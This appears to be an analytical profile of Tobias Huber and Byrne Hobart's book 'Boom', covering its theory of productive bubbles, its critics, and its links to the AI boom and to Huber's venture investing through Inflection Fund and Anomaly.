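Hobart has said in interviews that megaprojects and financial bubbles have more in common than people usually think, because both concentrate money and talent on one vision for a short time. That is a fair reason to study them together, but it doesn't show that speculation shares the good record of megaprojects. A reader who hears that "bubbles" produced the Moon landing may easily think better of the stock market than the evidence allows.

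All six cases in the book broadly succeeded, which adds to the problem. Hobart concedes that the Manhattan Project was lucky. He says that with a smaller budget and a wrong guess about the design, it would have been remembered as a boondoggle, and Congress would have held hearings about how physicists had tricked the government. To show that bubbles cause breakthroughs, Hobart and Huber would have to compare these projects with failures that had just as much money and conviction. The New Atlantis found little in the book on tulip mania or on Theranos, the blood-testing company that turned out to be a fraud.

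The Bayesian Investor review also disputes the claim that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy, citing Wright's law, by which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If Wright's law explains the drop in chip prices, chips got cheaper because companies gained experience making them, whether or not anyone believed in a schedule. The two explanations are compatible, however, because confidence in future demand may have persuaded companies to make more chips.

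### The religious explanation

Huber thinks the spiritual argument is what sets *Boom* apart from other books on bubbles. He attributes risk aversion to a crisis of meaning that began when secular societies gave up the idea of anything transcendent. He therefore sees stagnation as a religious problem that technocrats cannot solve, and told Blaze Media that "we also need to reconquer the soul."

Arena Magazine's reviewer was not convinced that spiritual weakness is the root cause of stagnation. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Bubble* (2025), a mostly admiring review, questions what the authors mean by transcendence. The reviewer thinks they hedge between making humanity godlike and recognising something above humanity. He prefers the second meaning and mentions that the Apollo 8 crew read from Genesis on a broadcast to Earth. The reading is good evidence that faith mattered to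 some people in the space programme, but no evidence that a loss of faith slowed progress afterwards. It would help to know whether countries that became secular earlier also stagnated earlier, though even then wealth and ageing could explain both.

Hobart and Huber defend the idea that the slowdown has a spiritual cause with different degrees of confidence. Hobart told Thompson that applying a "totally secular framework" to the book would be perfectly valid. He also told City Journal that people are right to be suspicious of any theory that gives a single cause for the slowdown. Huber has called the cause "ultimately" spiritual. If Hobart is right, the argument about bubbles doesn't need the theology, which makes it easier to defend.

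### A blueprint or an exhortation

Stripe Press says that *Boom* "provides a blueprint for accelerating innovation". But Huber told Blaze Media, "we offer no high-level policy blueprint or investment strategies", and admitted that this might disappoint some readers. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless a general call to take more risks counts as a blueprint. In Lux Capital's podcast episode *Why financial booms and busts are the key to our progress*, Huber said the only concrete policy one could derive from the book was "more collective illusion".

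Both authors say the omission was deliberate. Hobart argues that most bubbles begin with people who cannot stop thinking about a new idea, so the change has to come at a personal level. Huber calls the book an exhortation and, in a deeper sense, a work of self-help. When the podcast's host pressed them, Hobart proposed special economic zones, and letting makers of advanced chips build first and go through environmental review later, with a large fine if they had done damage. Huber wanted more optimistic science fiction.

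The reviewer in The New Atlantis warned that *Boom*'s advice to individuals could easily lead a reader to join the next Theranos and help keep up the pretence in the hope of a late breakthrough. Hobart had addressed this risk in the podcast a few months earlier. He said there should be more people like Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, though he hoped the next one would not lie about life-saving treatments. He argued that the biggest successes make far more money than the biggest frauds destroy. That may be true in total, but the patients who got unreliable blood tests did not share in those gains. The reviewer saw a better model in Tyler Shultz, the Theranos employee who exposed the fraud at great personal sacrifice.

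### The book in the AI boom

Huber's known comments on the book date from around its launch, and Hobart gave most of the interviews, often alone. Other people have continued the discussion since then, mainly because of AI. Hobart and Huber had kept AI to a small part of the book because, Hobart said, healthcare and space could produce bubbles too. But they called generative AI an especially striking example of excessive risk-taking and over-investment. The Bayesian Investor reviewer replied in December 2024 that he did not see such excess yet but expected it soon.

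Within a year Thompson was citing *Boom* at length to argue that AI was in a bubble and that this could be a good thing. By then OpenAI had made deals worth $1.4 trillion on reported revenue of $13 billion. He credited Carlota Perez with showing that bubbles leave physical infrastructure behind, and Hobart and Huber with adding that they also get many people to invent things at the same time. He worried that AI chips wear out or become obsolete within about five years, whereas railways and cables last for decades, but new power stations and chip factories made him more hopeful. In *Agents Over Bubbles*, published on Stratechery in March 2026, he changed his mind and concluded that AI was not in a bubble, though he joked that this might be the best evidence that it was.

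## Investing, from trading to Anomaly

Huber was already a trader when he began his doctorate, according to INET, but what he traded, and how well, is not public. Before *Boom* came out, he and Hobart started a venture called Inflection Fund, which was listed on AngelList, a platform for start-up investing. According to his biography in that listing, Huber had co-founded an unnamed quantitative research and investment firm. Firms of this kind usually pick trades with statistical models. He had also advised family offices, which manage the fortunes of wealthy families, on Bitcoin and early-stage technology.

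Neither job's description gives a date. The unnamed firm may be the same business as the earlier trading, since both descriptions pair research with investing. Dates would matter most for the Bitcoin advice, because in March 2018 Huber's own research put bitcoin's value at about a quarter of its market price or less, and a client who trusted that model would not have bought any. In *Boom, busts, and long term progress with Byrne Hobart*, the podcaster Patrick McKenzie said that "to my understanding" Huber had worked in investment management and crypto, which fits the biography but adds no detail.

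By the time of the AngelList biography, Huber was also an angel investor, putting his own money into very young companies. He has not publicly named any of them.

### Syndicates and funds

When *Boom* came out, Huber told Blaze Media that he and Hobart would keep investing in frontier tech "through our syndicate" while "formalizing our tech investing with a fund structure". Investors use "frontier tech" to mean young companies in technically hard fields such as defence, space, energy and robotics.

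In a syndicate, a lead investor finds a start-up that is raising money, agrees on terms and sends the deal to a list of backers. Each backer decides deal by deal whether to invest. Those who invest usually pool their money in a company that exists only to hold the shares, so the start-up gains one new shareholder instead of many. If the shares later sell at a profit, the lead commonly keeps 20% of the profit.

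Backers of a fund promise money, often for ten years, before they know which companies the manager will choose. The manager typically takes 20% of the profit too, plus a fee of about 2% a year. But the 20% is usually calculated on the profit from all the fund's investments together, not deal by deal as in a syndicate.

Suppose a backer puts $10,000 into each of five start-ups. Four fail and the fifth returns $100,000.

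| | Syndicate | Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Invested | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Fees over ten years | none | $10,000 |
| Profit on which the 20% is due | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| Lead's or manager's share | $18,000 | $8,000 |
| Backer's gain | $32,000 | $32,000 |

With these numbers, the backer does equally well either way. The bigger difference is that a syndicate's backer can skip the one winning deal. Someone who joins three of the five deals, without knowing in advance which will win, has a 40% chance of missing it.

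A fund also suits Huber's theory better than a syndicate does. He thinks the most valuable projects look unreasonable at the start. A syndicate lead has to persuade a new group of people to back each one, while a fund manager has to persuade backers only once. The drawback is that the backers can't then refuse a deal if they think the manager has got carried away.

### The Inflection Fund

The Inflection Fund was probably the syndicate Huber meant, despite its name, since it is their only known joint venture from before the book. This isn't certain, because the listing uses "LPs" (limited partners), the usual term for a fund's backers. The fund's name matches *Boom*'s term for bubbles in which investors expect a radically different future.

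Hobart and Huber said they were backing "frontier ideas and high-thymos founders". They use *thymos*, the Greek word Plato used for the part of the soul that cares about honour, to mean relentless drive. The companies also needed the potential for outsized returns and a large impact on society. Hobart and Huber planned to make five investments a year at the pre-seed and seed stages, the first rounds of outside money, when a company may have little more than a prototype. Besides money, they offered founders introductions to investors and experts, and help with hiring.

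Judging founders by character is normal at this stage, because their companies have few sales. But drive is much easier to recognise in people who have already succeeded, and many driven founders fail. The listing also credits small teams with transformative progress, which is an odd lesson to draw from projects as large as Apollo.

Five investments a year is not many for a strategy that depends on rare successes. If one seed investment in twenty becomes a huge success, which is a plausible assumption, an investor has a 23% chance of making at least one such investment in a year. Over four years and twenty investments the chance rises to 64%, so more than a third of equally skilled investors would still have no huge success. Hobart and Huber have not published any returns or a list of the companies they backed this way.

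### Patrick Blumenthal and Anomaly

The fund structure turned out to be Anomaly, which the investor Patrick Blumenthal runs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Patrick Blumenthal*, a short profile, mentions earlier jobs at On Deck, which grew from four people to more than 250 while he was there, and at Village Global, a $500 million fund whose backers include Jeff Bezos and Bill Gates. Blumenthal is a non-resident fellow at the foundation, which also published one of the more admiring reviews of *Boom*. There is no sign that he was involved in the review.

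The fullest account of Anomaly is William Martin's *Interview with Patrick Blumenthal, Founder of Anomaly Fund* (2025). Martin, an investor, had put money into Blumenthal's first fund and did not question him hard.

Blumenthal bases his case for frontier tech on a comparison with software. Software start-ups became cheap to build once they could rent servers from Amazon and take payments through Stripe, and he thinks the same is now happening to physical technology. Private companies sell satellite launches, materials testing and intelligence analysis, all of which government agencies once monopolised. A start-up can buy these services and concentrate on what it does better than others, so ideas that used to cost too much become worth trying. *Boom* makes a similar argument that each investment in a boom makes the others more sensible.

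Huber departs from *Boom* on the role of the state. He told Martin that start-ups must lead the next Manhattan Projects, whereas the original and Apollo were both government programmes. He also said that the space programme took more than 2.5% of GDP at its peak. That figure is far too high, since NASA's whole budget never reached 1% of GDP.

Blumenthal named only one investment, Allen Control Systems, a company in Austin, Texas, that builds robotic gun turrets to shoot down drones. He argues that current defences make no financial sense because armies fire million-dollar missiles at $5,000 drones. The company's founders had worked on nuclear reactors for the US Navy and had sold their previous company to DoorDash. In March 2025 they closed a $30 million funding round. The company named Craft Ventures as the lead investor and Inspired Capital and Rally Ventures as participants in its announcement,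 but didn't mention Anomaly. Companies often leave small early backers out of such announcements, so this is no reason to doubt Blumenthal, but the size and date of his stake are unknown. Martin says Anomaly also invested in a hypersonic weapons company and an AI-based design platform, but doesn't name either. Anomaly made all these investments before Huber arrived, at least by Blumenthal's account, so they can't count as Huber's picks.

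By then, many other investors were interested in defence. Fortune (2025), citing the data company PitchBook, reported that American defence start-ups had raised $2.5 billion in the previous year, up from $299 million in 2019. This eightfold rise in five years could be the early part of a bubble in Huber's sense, or a sensible response to the war in Ukraine. If it is a bubble, it is closer to the kind Huber approves of in *Boom*, since venture investors mostly buy shares rather than lend.

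Martin asked what Hobart and Huber had changed. Blumenthal replied that frontier tech lacks knowledge more than money, and that their book felt like "scholarly validation of our existing thesis". He said Hobart's newsletter would help Anomaly spot technological shifts early, and that the newsletter's readers would help it find founders, sometimes years before they start a company. He named no separate task for Huber. By this account, Huber contributed his half of the book and whatever contacts he had.

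### Founding partner or later arrival

The publisher's biographical notes for *Boom* describe Hobart and Huber each as "a founding partner at Anomaly, a frontier tech investment firm". That is hard to reconcile with Blumenthal's account. In the interview Martin published on 10 April 2025, Blumenthal said he had started Anomaly Fund "last year". He had announced the next fund the day before, and Martin described Hobart and Huber as joining that one.

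Both can be true, because a venture firm may raise a new fund every few years, with different partners each time. Blumenthal could have raised the first fund alone in 2024 and then formed a larger partnership for the second, with himself, Hobart and Huber as founding partners. This is the most likely reading, although Blumenthal also spoke of Hobart and Huber "joining Anomaly", as if the firm already existed.

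"Founding partner" may also be a courtesy title that young firms sometimes give to people who join early. Or the three may have agreed to work together well before the announcement. But Huber was probably not yet running a fund when *Boom* came out, since his remark to Blaze Media was still about setting one up. None of these explanations implies that he founded the 2024 fund.

A private fund that raises money in the United States usually files a short notice with the securities regulator, listing its executives and the amount raised. No known filing names Huber or Blumenthal in connection with Anomaly, and the firm has no known website, so the size of the second fund and Huber's share in it are unknown.

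Two other firms with similar names do have public records. One is Anomaly Ventures, an early-stage defence investor. According to Altss' *ANOMALY GP I*, a commercial database entry, it raised a fund in 2022, backed a company called Picogrid and has shown no activity since mid-2024. Apart from the similar names, the only evidence that Blumenthal's fund is its successor is that he also backs defence companies and started in 2024. Altss doesn't name anyone who ran Anomaly Ventures. The other firm is a New York hedge fund with $1.65 billion in reported holdings in early 2026. 13Foresight's *Anomaly Capital Management, LP* names Michael Shen as its founder, and it has no apparent connection to Huber.

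Huber's position in 2026 is unclear, because the dated references to him as a partner are from spring 2025. Blumenthal still uses the Anomaly name. The Apple Podcasts listing for his interview show, *ANOMALY*, has a 2026 copyright, though the latest episodes are from 2025.

### Practising what the book preaches

Huber told Blaze Media that he invests because "we need to practice what we preach." Seed investing involves the kind of risk that *Boom* recommends. But *Boom* offers no investment strategies, so Anomaly applies the book's general attitude rather than a method that readers could check.

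Running a fund is still a fairly safe way to take risks. The reviewer in The New Atlantis pointed out that venture capitalists expect nearly all of their companies to fail and spread their money so that one success can pay for the rest. She calls them "breeders of bubbles", but they have some protection when a bubble bursts. A manager who invests other people's money is safer still, because the manager shares in any profits and collects fees even if every company fails. By this measure, Huber took more risk as an angel investor than he does as a partner in a fund.

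According to the review of *Boom*, Hobart and Huber think people should take bigger risks with their time and identity than with their savings, and that most will find it easier to get into a promising bubble as an employee than as an investor. An employee has only one job at a time and so can't diversify. They answer that a failed investment leaves nothing behind, whereas the memory of having tried to change the world with a small group of people "is timeless". The founders and engineers at Allen Control Systems are risking their time and identity in this way. Huber has taken some of that risk himself by putting his name to an ambitious book, and he told Blaze Media that he and Hobart had to accept "some reputational risk".

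The book's argument also falls short of a case for investing in a fund. If bubbles benefit society even when most investors lose money, a government or a philanthropist has good reason to welcome them. But an investor also needs to own the few companies that succeed, and to have bought them cheaply enough. According to its listing, the Inflection Fund seeks both outsized returns and a large social impact, but the history in *Boom* suggests that large social impact often comes without outsized returns.

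Huber now has a financial interest in his own thesis, since a partner in a frontier-tech fund gains when more people want to start and finance such companies. He was already defending productive bubbles in 2017, years before Anomaly existed, so he did not invent the thesis to sell the fund. It is too early to tell whether the thesis makes him a good investor, because companies at this stage often need seven to ten years to reach a sale or a stock-market listing, and the failures usually come first.
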